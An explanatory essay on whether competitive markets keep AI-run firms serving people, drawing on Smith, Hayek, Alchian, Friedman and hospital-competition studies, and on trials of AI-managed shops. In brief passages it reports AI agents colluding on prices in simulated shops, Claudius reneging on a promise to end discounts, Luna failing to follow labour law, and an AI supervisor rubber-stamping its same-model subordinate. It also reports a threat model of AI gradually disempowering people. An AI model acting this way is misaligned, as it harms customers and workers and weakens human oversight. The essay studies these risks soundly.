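# Do Competitive Markets Keep AI-Run Organizations Serving People?

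## What is the claim, and what is an AI-run firm?

Economists have argued since Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people can depend on businesses without depending on the kindness of whoever runs them. A baker who sells stale bread at a high price loses trade to the baker across the road. AI systems now help run businesses, and in a few small shops they do most of the managing. A newer question is whether Smith's argument still applies when software manages the business.

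The claim is that people need not make organizations benevolent, because an organization that fails people loses customers, workers and investors to those that serve them better. In this process, which economists call market selection, profitable firms grow and others imitate them, while unprofitable firms shrink or close. Nobody involved has to care about anybody else's welfare, so it should not matter much whether the manager is a kind person, a greedy one or a computer program.

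Three claims of different strength are easy to confuse here. The weakest is that markets serve people on average, meaning that over many firms and many years, people in competitive economies get more of what they want than they otherwise would. This can be true even if plenty of firms cheat their customers. A stronger claim is that markets serve people reliably, so that any firm in any trade will either treat people well or lose out to competitors, and nobody needs to watch it closely. A good average does not establish this. The strongest claim is that markets will keep serving people when AI systems run the firms.

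That last statement needs an extra premise, because nearly all the experience behind the other two comes from firms that people managed and staffed. The premise is that competition, rather than the people inside those firms, kept them serving human wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) rejects it. The paper argues that economies have stayed fairly well matched to human wants partly through deliberate acts such as consumer choice, and partly because they could not function without human labour and thought. It adds that the importance of this dependence "can be hard to recognize because we have never seen its absence". If this is right, the claim is weaker for firms that need hardly any workers, because they have little to fear from workers leaving.

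### A town with several bakeries

Suppose a town has five bakeries. Each is a firm, an organization that buys inputs (flour, ovens, people's working hours) and sells what it makes under one management. If a bakery takes in $10,000 in a month and pays $9,000 for flour, rent, wages and loan interest, its profit is $1,000. The person who keeps that profit, usually the owner, is called the residual claimant because they get whatever income is left after the firm has met all its fixed obligations. The miller and the shop assistant get an agreed price and wage whether trade is good or bad, but the owner may get nothing, and so has the strongest reason to make sure the bread sells.

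The bakeries compete when a customer who dislikes one can easily use another. If one of them raises its loaf from $4 to $6 without improving it, people walk two streets further and its profit falls. If one family owns all five, or if the owners settle on $6 together (as AI agents running simulated shops have sometimes done), customers gain nothing by walking to another bakery.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named two options for an unhappy customer, exit (leaving for a rival) and voice (complaining). Workers and investors have the same choice. The market argument relies almost entirely on exit, which works even when a firm ignores complaints. But a bakery owner whose sales fall by a tenth cannot tell from that alone whether the problem was the price, the bread or the queue.

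Suppose one of the owners retires and hires a manager. The manager may put a nephew on the payroll, buy a showier oven than the shop needs or go home early, and the owner, who sees only the monthly accounts, may never find out. This is the owner-manager problem, or agency problem. A person who acts for someone else has their own aims and usually knows more about what is going on. Competition helps a little, because a bakery that pays an idle nephew has higher costs than its four rivals. A more direct remedy is oversight, in which the owner checks what the manager does and has the power to stop or correct it. When the manager is an AI system, humans do the checking and hold that power.

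Competition does not help reduce the smoke from bakeries. If a bakery's wood oven blackens the washing in the next yard, the neighbour bears a cost that is not included in the price of a loaf. Economists call such a cost an externality (the word also covers benefits to outsiders). If the neighbour doesn't eat bread, they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Competition even discourages a fix, because a bakery that paid for a filter would have to charge more than the four that did not.

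Alignment is how closely the aims of a system or organization match the wishes of the people it is meant to serve. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word both to single AI systems and to whole economies. The town example shows why both uses are necessary, since the hired manager may do exactly what the owner wants while the bakery fills the street with smoke. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same point about AI, that a system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's.

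### Degrees of AI control

How much of this changes when the bakery adopts AI depends on which decisions the AI takes over. At the low end, the AI is a tool that forecasts Saturday's demand for croissants, and the baker decides what to order. Somewhat further along, the AI makes some decisions within limits. For example, it may reorder flour up to a set sum, while a human manager does everything else and can change the sum.

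A firm can also have an AI manager under a human board. The AI system picks suppliers, sets prices, hires staff and draws up the rota. Humans own the firm, read the reports, and can overrule or replace the manager. In the most fully AI-run firms, no human takes part in any decision, and people are involved only as customers and perhaps as shareholders.

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make most of the operating and managerial decisions. This includes firms where an AI manager reports to a board and firms where no human makes any decisions. A supermarket that only uses software to set its prices is not AI-run. The line between the two kinds of AI-run firm is blurry in practice, because a board that approves everything put in front of it provides little real oversight. Ownership is separate from control. For example, a teachers' pension fund could own a bakery in which no human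 makes any decisions, and the profits would go to retired teachers.

Some people are aiming for firms that run without human involvement. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI systems by letting them run real businesses. Its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, carries the slogan "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The company presents this as safety work, arguing that safety through human involvement "is a mirage" and that researchers should study other ways of controlling AI in real deployments.

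### AI-run shops in 2025 and 2026

Andon Labs helped set up the best-documented trials. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the earliest in *Project Vend*. It was a shop that ran for about a month in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic staff. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler, which the model had no way of knowing.

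The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it gave staff a 25% discount although they were almost its only customers. After an employee questioned the discounts, it announced it would end them, but within days it was offering them again. This is an odd failure to compare with the claim, because the customers got bargains at the residual claimant's expense. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests. An owner with rent to pay would have replaced Claudius or closed the shop.

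Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December post, describes phase two, which used newer models and expanded to New York and London. Weeks at a loss largely disappeared. Much of the improvement came from letting Claudius see what it had paid for each item and requiring it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also put an AI "chief executive" above Claudius, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared its blind spots, so the chief executive was a poor check on Claudius.

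People supervised the agents closely throughout. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so that a person had to check every purchase. Staff stopped the agents from signing a fixed-price contract for future onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. They also pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard, let alone at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human support. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the vending business had done so well within six months that it had become "a bit boring", though he is not a neutral source.

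Shops open to the public have done worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique, and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude models, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna used the title "de facto CEO" and mentioned a "board of advisers" at Andon Labs.

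That board does more than most boards. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), a monitoring system alerts the lab when Luna breaks its instructions, and the lab is the workers' legal employer. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it did not act on a worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. After lab staff prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy, it recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Much of the press reported that an AI had fired a person, which is only loosely true.

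After five months the shop had a little over $60,000 left, on revenue of about $20,000 and AI costs of about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. News Anyway puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over the five months. Together with the AI costs, that leaves almost nothing for wages and stock, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the shop's costs from elsewhere, and the loss may be larger than it looks. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the lab. If that is even partly right, Andon Market is a weak test of the claim, because it would stay open even if the neighbourhood stopped shopping there.

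The same goes for Andon Café in Stockholm, which opened that April under an agent named Mona, running at first on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona competently secured permits, set up electricity and internet, and advertised for staff, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. It ordered 120 eggs too, though the café had no stove, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026). By May, the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, although The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) notes that one-time setup costs took much of the money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the cost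 of running the model matched or exceeded revenue.

One reason may be that the café had almost nothing to eat. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a secondhand Vietnamese account that deserves some caution, reports that Mona cancelled all pastries and fresh food in the summer because too much went unsold, leaving only wrapped chocolate balls. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some vowing not to return. A wall telephone meant for customers to give the manager their opinions repeated the opening hours. Voice therefore had no effect, and although customers used exit, that had not corrected the manager by November either.

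None of these shops reached the far end of the scale. The closest case is a trial market that Anthropic ran among its own staff, in which Claude agents haggled over employees' belongings, a much narrower task than running a firm. Once trading began, no human intervened and the agents did not ask anyone for approval.

### What counts as a human interest

Even a well-run AI bakery would serve people only in some senses. The claim is strongest for wants that people pay for. If the townspeople will buy rye bread on Sundays, a bakery earns more by selling it, whether a person or a program manages the bakery. But what people pay for is an imperfect guide to what they value. Edelman and colleagues point out that purchases also reflect impulse, addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and that the choices alone don't show which is which. A bakery's accounts would look much the same whether it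 had learned to make its buns compulsive or delicious.

Markets respond mainly to purchasing power, the share of total spending that a group can direct, and far less to wants that people cannot pay for. A family without money wants bread as much as anyone, but this does not affect the price. A town can therefore have five thriving bakeries and some hungry people. Competition may make bread cheaper, but charity or the state has to feed those who still cannot afford it.

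Competition only partly protects people's safety. People will pay for safe bread if they can tell which bread is safe, and a bakery that visibly poisons its customers will not last. Being able to leave protects people much less when the harm is slow or hidden, or falls on someone other than the buyer. Shoppers at Andon Market, for example, would not have noticed how its staff were treated. According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the workers watched for it themselves.

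Then there is control over the future, meaning people's ability to decide what kind of economy and society they live in, and to change course if they dislike the result. People can't buy this control, and it is hard to see how customers could withhold money from a firm for eroding it a little. Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which people stay wealthy in absolute terms, and may even grow wealthier, while AI systems make a rising share of economic decisions and growth depends less and less on human preferences. They count that as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls.

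## Why would competition make firms serve people?

Long before software ran any shops, economists had explained why a shopkeeper's character might not matter much. Their argument has five steps.

1. A seller who wants money has to offer buyers something they would rather have than the money.
2. Buyers and sellers learn from prices what is scarce and what other people want, so nobody has to plan the whole economy.
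3. If everyone trades at such prices, and certain assumptions hold, no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.
4. Firms that do badly by their customers lose money and close, even if no manager aims at profit or understands the market.
5. A firm that seeks profit within society's rules therefore serves people, and its managers need no other aim.

None of these steps requires managers to be kind, or even human. The argument therefore appeals to people who expect AI systems to run firms, because nobody yet knows how to check an AI system's motives reliably.

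### Self-interest and the freedom to leave

Smith's chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour* begins with how many strangers each person depends on. A spaniel gets its dinner by fawning on its master. People sometimes fawn too, but nobody has time to befriend everyone who contributes to a meal, so buyers offer a bargain instead. The butcher, the brewer and the baker provide dinner "from their regard to their own interest".

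This explains why a baker sells bread, but not why the bread is any good. A town's only baker could follow his own interest by selling stale loaves. Smith addresses this in a later chapter, *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, which attacks the guilds, associations that controlled who could practise a trade in a town. Their defenders claimed that this control kept up standards. Smith replied that the real discipline on a workman comes from his customers, because his fear of losing their business restrains his frauds and corrects his negligence. Guilds weaken that discipline, since people have to hire guild members however they behave. Smith wrote that in many guild towns, anyone who wanted decent work had to order it from the suburbs, where workmen had only their reputation to depend on, and smuggle it in.

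The phrase "invisible hand" appears in Book IV of *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, where Smith argues against barriers to imports. He says that a merchant who invests at home for his own security and gain ends up serving the public without meaning to. Smith claimed only that such a merchant "frequently" does more for society than one who sets out to help it, not that every firm does.

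### What buyers and sellers learn from prices

Even a baker who wants to please customers has to know what they want and what it costs to supply it. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was the central problem of any economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that the relevant facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in many people's heads. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will come up for sale next week. A central planner could not collect such facts as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine the right decision.

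In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms that use tin economize on it, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer too, and their users adjust. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although hardly any of them know why it became scarcer. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network in which each producer needs to watch only a few dials.

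An AI manager could read prices as well as a human one. If a harvest fails abroad, a bakery's software needs only the new price of flour to decide whether to bake more rye. Hayek's reasoning also favours many AI-run firms over one very large one. He defined competition as planning by many separate people and placed monopoly halfway between competition and central planning.

But he added that prices do this less well as they become more rigid. Prices also don't reflect the wants of people who have no money to spend.

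### The first welfare theorem

Economists later gave Smith's idea a mathematical form, and Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the modern version, the first welfare theorem, in 1951. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every buyer has chosen the best basket of goods they can afford, every firm has chosen its most profitable plan, and supply equals demand. According to the theorem, under certain assumptions any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

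An example with numbers shows how the proof works. Suppose a town consists of Ann and Ben, who each have $100 to spend from wages and shares in the local firms. An official proposes a rearrangement that would make Ann happier and leave Ben just as happy. At current prices, Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than $100, say $105, or she would already have bought it. Ben's new basket must cost at least $100. If it cost $95, he could have bought it, spent the remaining $5 on something else he likes, and been happier than he is.

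Together the new baskets cost at least $205. But the firms have already chosen the plans that yield the most at these prices, and those plans yield $200, so the town can't produce the baskets the official wants. The same addition works for any number of people and firms.

Each assumption supports a particular part of this proof:

- Everyone takes prices as given. A bakery big enough to raise the price of bread by baking less would do so, and the town would then not be producing the most valuable mix of goods.
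- There are no externalities. If the bakery's smoke bothers Ben, his contentment depends on more than what is in his basket.
- Buyers know what they are buying. Otherwise Ann may have passed over a basket she would have preferred.
- Markets are complete, so that everything people care about has a price, including goods delivered later or only in some circumstances. Ann cannot buy something that nobody sells.
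- People can always find some small change that they would like better. The claim about Ben's spare $5 needs this.

Real markets never meet all of these conditions, so the theorem is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a description of any actual town. Even where it holds, it guarantees little about fairness, because an economy in which Ann has $199 and Ben has $1 can be efficient.

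The theorem doesn't depend on managers' character, which helps the optimists' case, but it doesn't depend on who the buyers are either. The proof still works if Ben is an AI system that owns shares and spends its income on computing power, and an outcome that is efficient for Ann and that version of Ben may do very little for other people.

### Selection without good motives

The theorem assumes that firms maximize profit, but real managers often don't know how. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that "maximize profit" is not a meaningful instruction under uncertainty. Each choice has a range of possible results, and a manager choosing between a safe plan and a riskier one with a higher average profit cannot say which is the "maximum". He argued instead that the market selects the firms that make a profit, whether or not their managers know how to maximize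 it.

He first imagined an economy without foresight. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveller has changed course.

Firms work the same way in Alchian's account. Suppose wages rise and every employer insists that this has not changed how many people they hire. Firms that happen to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour. Alchian then added human effort to the account. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and some copy badly and stumble on something better. He matched imitation to heredity, innovation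 to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), an entry in a standard dictionary of economics, still opens with his criterion that firms making profits survive and those making losses disappear.

The economist Sidney Winter objected that if a firm succeeds by accident, nobody knows which of its habits to copy. This matters less when the manager is software, because an owner can install an exact copy of a successful AI manager in ten more shops without knowing why it succeeded. However, Alchian's process also needs variety among competing firms. If most firms run on a few models from a few companies, competition has fewer kinds of manager to select from.

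### A bakery that cheapens its bread

In the town with five bakeries, each bakery sells 2,500 loaves a month at $4. Ingredients cost $2 a loaf, and rent, wages and interest come to $4,000 a month, which leaves a monthly profit of $1,000. One bakery then switches to poor flour, which cuts its ingredient cost to $1.60 a loaf, but still charges $4. Suppose the customers who leave spread evenly across the other four bakeries, which have enough oven space to serve them.

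| Customers who notice and leave | Monthly profit of the bakery with poor flour | Monthly profit of each other bakery |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $1,400 | $1,125 |
| 20% | $800 | $1,250 |
| 40% | −$400 | $1,500 |

If 40% of customers leave, the bakery loses money every month until it goes back to good flour, changes its manager or closes. The switch to poor flour breaks even if one customer in six leaves, because it saves $0.40 on a loaf that now brings in $2.40 more than its ingredients cost. The bakery would lose the same $400 whether its manager was cynical, was conscientious and bought the poor flour by mistake, or was an AI system.

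### Profit within the rules

In the newspaper essay *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) turned this reasoning into advice for managers. He argued that executives work for a firm's owners and should generally make as much money for them as they can while obeying the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the firm's interest requires is spending other people's money, which may come from shareholders, customers or workers. Friedman called this taxation by someone nobody elected. He thought such executives would not last, because the owners would fire them, and customers and employees could leave for less scrupulous firms.

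This last point also counts against the optimists, because customers can desert a bakery that pays for a smoke filter. Friedman's conclusion therefore depends on his condition that firms stay within "the rules of the game", by which he meant open competition without deception or fraud. The smoke continues unless the rules forbid it, and he accepted that society cannot avoid using politics altogether.

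An AI manager fits part of Friedman's description better than a person does. He listed commitments that might pull an executive away from the owners' interests, including family, church, clubs and conscience, and an AI system has no family or club. It is less clear where an AI manager would learn ethical custom. Human managers learn much of it from living among other people, while an AI manager has only its training and instructions. At Andon Market, these were not enough to make Luna follow labour law reliably.

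### Extending the argument to AI

The economist Tyler Cowen made an early version of the optimist case in April 2023. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen complained that Hendrycks offered no formal model, although biology and economics have many, and proposed two ideas that any such model should include.

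Cowen's first idea was that people will use and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He therefore expected that "at least for a while, AIs will evolve to please us". Some buyers might want ruthless systems, but he doubted that most would, since most people don't look for ruthlessness when hiring an assistant. In a related reply, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the selection of AI systems to the domestication of animals.

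Cowen's second idea was to treat an AI system the way economists treat a hired manager, and write it a contract. One standard contract lets the manager rent the bakery for a fixed sum and keep whatever is left. Any loss from shirking then comes out of his own income, so he has no reason to shirk. This works perfectly if he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares about his average income and not how much it varies. A risk-averse manager wants a steadier wage and will work less hard for it, though often still a fair amount. Cowen suggested that the same would be true of AI systems, and that if they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

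That October he returned to the subject in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, welcoming a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes in which self-promoting machines ruin an efficient market unless people can see how they work. He suggested three changes that might lead to a less gloomy result:

- The model assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling all the inputs doubles the output. If costs rose with size, machines that mainly make more of themselves would find it harder to keep multiplying.
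- As Cowen read the draft, the humans in it can only destroy a misbehaving machine when they catch it. They could have contracts as well.
- The machines might gain at the expense of other machines, and not of people.

Cowen did not work out how these changes would affect the model, so they are only reasons to doubt its conclusion.

His argument is about AI systems, so applying it to firms takes another step. An AI-run firm has to please both its customers, who can leave, and its owners, who can replace the manager. Each group guards against a failure that the other might tolerate. Claudius, for example, satisfied its customers but would not have satisfied an ordinary owner. The need to please both groups is probably the best reason to expect AI-run firms to behave at least as well as other firms.

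Cowen limited both ideas to the early stages, while people still choose which AI systems to use, but the claim at issue is that markets will *keep* serving people. Another weakness is that his contract makes the manager the residual claimant, so if the manager is an AI system, it keeps the profits and the human owner collects a fixed rent. The contract also needs an AI system that wants money, and there may be no contract that motivates one that doesn't.

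### When profit and service coincide

If Alchian is right, profitable firms will survive, but helpful firms may not. Similarly, studies of manufacturers have found that survival is more closely tied to profit than to efficiency. Alchian's argument therefore supports the optimists only where serving people is the most profitable thing to do.

The bakeries show how easily firms can earn more by serving customers worse. If only one customer in ten can taste the difference, poor flour raises a bakery's profit from $1,000 to $1,400, so other bakeries have good reason to copy it. Suppose that customers who notice always move to a bakery with good bread and the rest stay where they are. The copying then stops with three bakeries selling poor bread, each earning $1,400, and two selling good bread, each earning $1,750. If one of the three switched back to good flour, it would earn only about $1,333.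 Just over half the town's loaves are now poor, and every bakery earns more than before. Competition on price might eventually make the poor bread cheaper, but customers who can't taste the difference would still not know what they were eating.

Alchian also treats success as relative, so profits go to firms that beat their actual rivals, "even if all the competitors loaf". If all five bakeries hired the same AI manager and it tended to ignore complaints, none would lose customers to the others for that reason.

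A long life also doesn't prove that a firm is good. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance. A few AI-run firms that prosper for several years would therefore be weak evidence for having AI run firms, unless people also knew how many others had failed.

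### A checklist of conditions

Six questions help judge whether the argument applies to a particular market. Each "no" removes part of the reason to expect profit-seeking firms to serve people.

1. *Do the firms really compete?* Smith thought that people in the same trade rarely met without plotting to raise prices, and that small trades found it easiest. Half a dozen wool-combers, he estimated, could hold up the work of a thousand spinners and weavers.
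2. *Can new firms enter?* When existing firms all treat people badly, someone has to be able to open a better one. Guilds prevented this by limiting apprentices. A master cutler in Sheffield could have only one at a time.
3. *Are prices informative?* An informative price reflects the true cost and quality of what is for sale. Buyers often need help from outside the market to judge quality. Smith thought that the sterling mark on silver protected them far better than any rule about how long the silversmith had trained.
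4. *Do people have the purchasing power?* If AI systems or the firms they run account for most of the spending, a market can work smoothly while producing mainly for them.
5. *Do people own the firms?* Friedman's manager serves the owners, and the profits in the welfare theorem go to the people who own shares. Without human owners, the profits of a well-run firm go elsewhere, and no person has the power to replace its manager.
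6. *Does someone other than the firms write the rules?* Friedman's doctrine relies on rules that firms obey. In the towns Smith described, traders and craftsmen controlled the local government, and each trade let the others pass rules against competition in return for its own. Townspeople paid more for each other's goods but also charged more for their own, so the cost fell on the countryside, which had no part in making the rules.

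## Has competition improved the conduct of ordinary firms?

Economists have compared firms that face strong competition with firms that face little, mostly on things buyers and workers can notice, such as prices, efficiency, management and quality. Competition has usually helped, though often only modestly. But in England in the 1990s, more competition between hospitals was associated with more deaths among heart-attack patients.

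These comparisons are difficult because good firms can themselves weaken competition. If the best of five bakeries wins nearly all the customers, a researcher comparing towns might see one dominant bakery with excellent bread and conclude that monopoly improves baking. The more convincing studies therefore examine cases where a government rule change raised or lowered competition for reasons unrelated to how good the firms already were.

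### Productivity and management

A more productive firm makes more from the same labour, machinery and materials, so it can charge less. In *Competition and Corporate Performance*, Nickell (1996) studied about 670 British companies. He thought the existing evidence that competition helped was weak and the theoretical reasons for expecting it to help were not overwhelming. He measured competition by the number of competitors a company had and by its rents, meaning profits above what it needed to stay in business. Productivity grew significantly faster in companies whose competitors had increased in number or whose rents were low. Companies that fail drop out of such samples, which can make competition look more beneficial than it was.

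Firms also faced pressure from lenders and owners. Dryden, Nickell and Nicolitsas (1996), in *What Makes Firms Perform Well?*, found that productivity grew faster in firms that owed a lot of interest relative to their cash flow, and in firms with a dominant outside shareholder from the financial sector. They found some evidence that either could partly substitute for competition.

In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) surveyed 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and Britain and scored how well each was managed. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, and more likely to survive. But every country also had a long tail of extremely badly managed firms. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and where families passed control to the eldest son. They calculated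 that these two factors together accounted for about half of the tail. The survey compared firms at a single point in time, so it can't prove that competition caused the better management.

Researchers later used the same survey at more than 12,000 firms in 35 countries, according to PEDL (2017), a research programme on private firms in poorer countries. On average, management accounted for about a quarter of the productivity gap between the United States and other countries. *Competition and Productivity* (Holmes and Schmitz, 2010) reviewed studies of industries where competition had changed sharply. Nearly all found that productivity rose when competition did, and much of the rise came from existing plants.

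### Prices and wages

Hospital prices tend to be higher where there is less competition. BenefitsPRO (2024), a trade publication, reports on a working paper about 304 American mergers between 2010 and 2015 involving hospitals within 50 miles of each other. Prices rose by an average of 1.2% within two years. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes a study of millions of private insurance transactions, which found that hospital prices were 15% higher in monopoly markets than in areas with at least four hospitals. The merger effect is probably smaller because many mergers still leave patients with some choice.

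The price increases also hurt people who never used those hospitals. The merger study found that each 1% rise in health care prices cut payroll and employment outside the health sector by 0.4%. American employers pay for much of their workers' health insurance, so a hospital that raises its prices makes it more expensive to employ a bricklayer or a shop assistant.

Competition can also help workers whom employers treat unfairly. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that discrimination costs employers money. Suppose prejudiced employers pay a white worker $700 a week but will pay an equally productive Black worker only $600. A less prejudiced firm can enter the market and hire the Black worker for $620, saving $80 a week compared with hiring the white worker. As more such firms open, they bid up Black workers' wages and the gap narrows, even if nobody becomes less prejudiced.

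Between the 1970s and the 1990s, American states loosened their restrictions on banks at different times, which made it possible to test whether competition improves how firms behave. Banks became more efficient, which made it easier for new firms of all kinds to open and compete for workers. In *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov (2014) used the differences in timing to compare states, looking at the part of the wage gap between Black and white workers that schooling and experience could not explain. In states with relatively high racial prejudice, deregulation removed about a quarter of this gap within five years, and workplaces became less segregated.

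This is good evidence for the optimists, because the new firms could reduce inequality without aiming to. But three quarters of the gap remained after five years, and the effect appeared only where employers were prejudiced enough for a less biased rival to profit. Becker's argument is also weaker when customers share the prejudice, since a firm can then profit by indulging it.

Later work on lending points the same way. *Bank Competition and Entrepreneurial Gaps*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that consumers complained less often of discrimination where competition between banks increased, especially in regions with many minority consumers. Allowing banks to open branches across state lines also narrowed the performance gap between firms owned by white or male entrepreneurs and firms owned by others.

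### Two reforms of English hospitals

Hospitals provide the clearest test. England's National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, introduced competition twice under different rules, and researchers could count deaths both times.

In 1991 the government separated the buyers of hospital care from the hospitals that provided it. Local health authorities bought care in bulk for the people in their area, and hospitals competed for the contracts. The two sides negotiated over price and quality, but the authorities had little information about quality. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for the next two years and then discouraged it.

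*Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) used this rise and fall to study hospital care, counting the rivals within a 30-minute drive of each hospital and tracking deaths among heart-attack patients from 1991 to 1999. Competition was associated with higher death rates and shorter waiting times. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had cut unmeasured aspects of quality to improve waiting times, which were closely watched. The trade magazine Hospital Healthcare reported that the harm more than cancelled a 7% gain from better technology. An earlier study, *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004), covered only 1995 to 1998 and found a small effect.

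The second reform gave the choice to patients. From January 2006, family doctors had to offer anyone who needed planned hospital treatment a choice of five hospitals, and an online booking system showed how far away each one was and how long the wait would be. The government set a fixed price for each procedure, so a hospital could earn more only by attracting more patients. Although the hospitals were public, their managers had reason to compete for patients, because the government could replace the managers of a hospital that performed badly and let strong hospitals keep any surplus.

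Every hospital in England came under the new rules at once, so there was no untouched group for comparison. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011; journal version 2013) relied on geography instead. A hospital in London has many rivals nearby and a rural hospital may have none, so the reform should have affected the London hospital more. The study compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007 using difference-in-differences. If death rates fell by two percentage points in places with many hospitals and by one point elsewhere, the method attributes the extra one-point fall to competition.

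The researchers measured competition with a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' shares of patients. A market split evenly between two hospitals scores 0.5, and one split evenly among five scores 0.2. They used shares predicted from patients' distance from each hospital and other characteristics, because with actual shares an excellent hospital that attracted everyone would have looked like a monopoly.

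After the reform, a hospital in a market 10% less concentrated had a heart-attack death rate about 2.5% lower, a difference of a third of a percentage point on an average of 13.2%. Deaths from all causes fell by about 0.7%, patients went home slightly sooner, and spending did not rise. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the published version found heart-attack survival 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least.

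To check whether the hospitals had already been on different paths, Gaynor and colleagues ran the same comparison on 2001 and 2003, before the reform, and found no effect. But the estimated effect of competition on heart-attack deaths after the reform was about 45% smaller, though still statistically significant, when they gave more weight to hospitals with more heart-attack patients. Without adjustments for patients' age and other characteristics, the effect on heart-attack deaths in hospital was not statistically significant, although the effects on deaths from all causes and on heart-attack deaths in any location were. Competition also made no clear difference to one common hospital infection or to waiting times. The immediate benefit was small because concentration had fallen by less than 3% on average by 2007. In the working paper, Gaynor and colleagues valued the lives saved at £227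 million, about 0.2% of the NHS budget.

In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues reached a similar estimate with a different method. They used individual patients' records from 2002 to 2008 to test whether the trend in heart-attack deaths changed after mid-2006. The death rate fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger (a typical gap between areas).

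The heart-attack patients did not choose their hospitals. Ambulances take them to the nearest one, which is one reason researchers use their death rates to measure quality. Hospitals were competing for people who needed planned operations, and the emergency patients seem to have benefited because managers improved the whole hospital. Cooper and colleagues cite a study in which better-managed English hospitals had fewer heart-attack deaths and hospitals with more rivals had better management. Competition for customers who can leave may therefore also protect some who can't, at least when both groups depend on the same staff and managers.

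### Why the two reforms had opposite results

The reforms differed in who chose the hospital, who set the price and what the chooser could find out.

| | 1990s market | 2006 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hospital | Local health authorities, buying in bulk | Patients, with their doctor's advice |
| Price | Authorities and hospitals negotiated it | The government set it |
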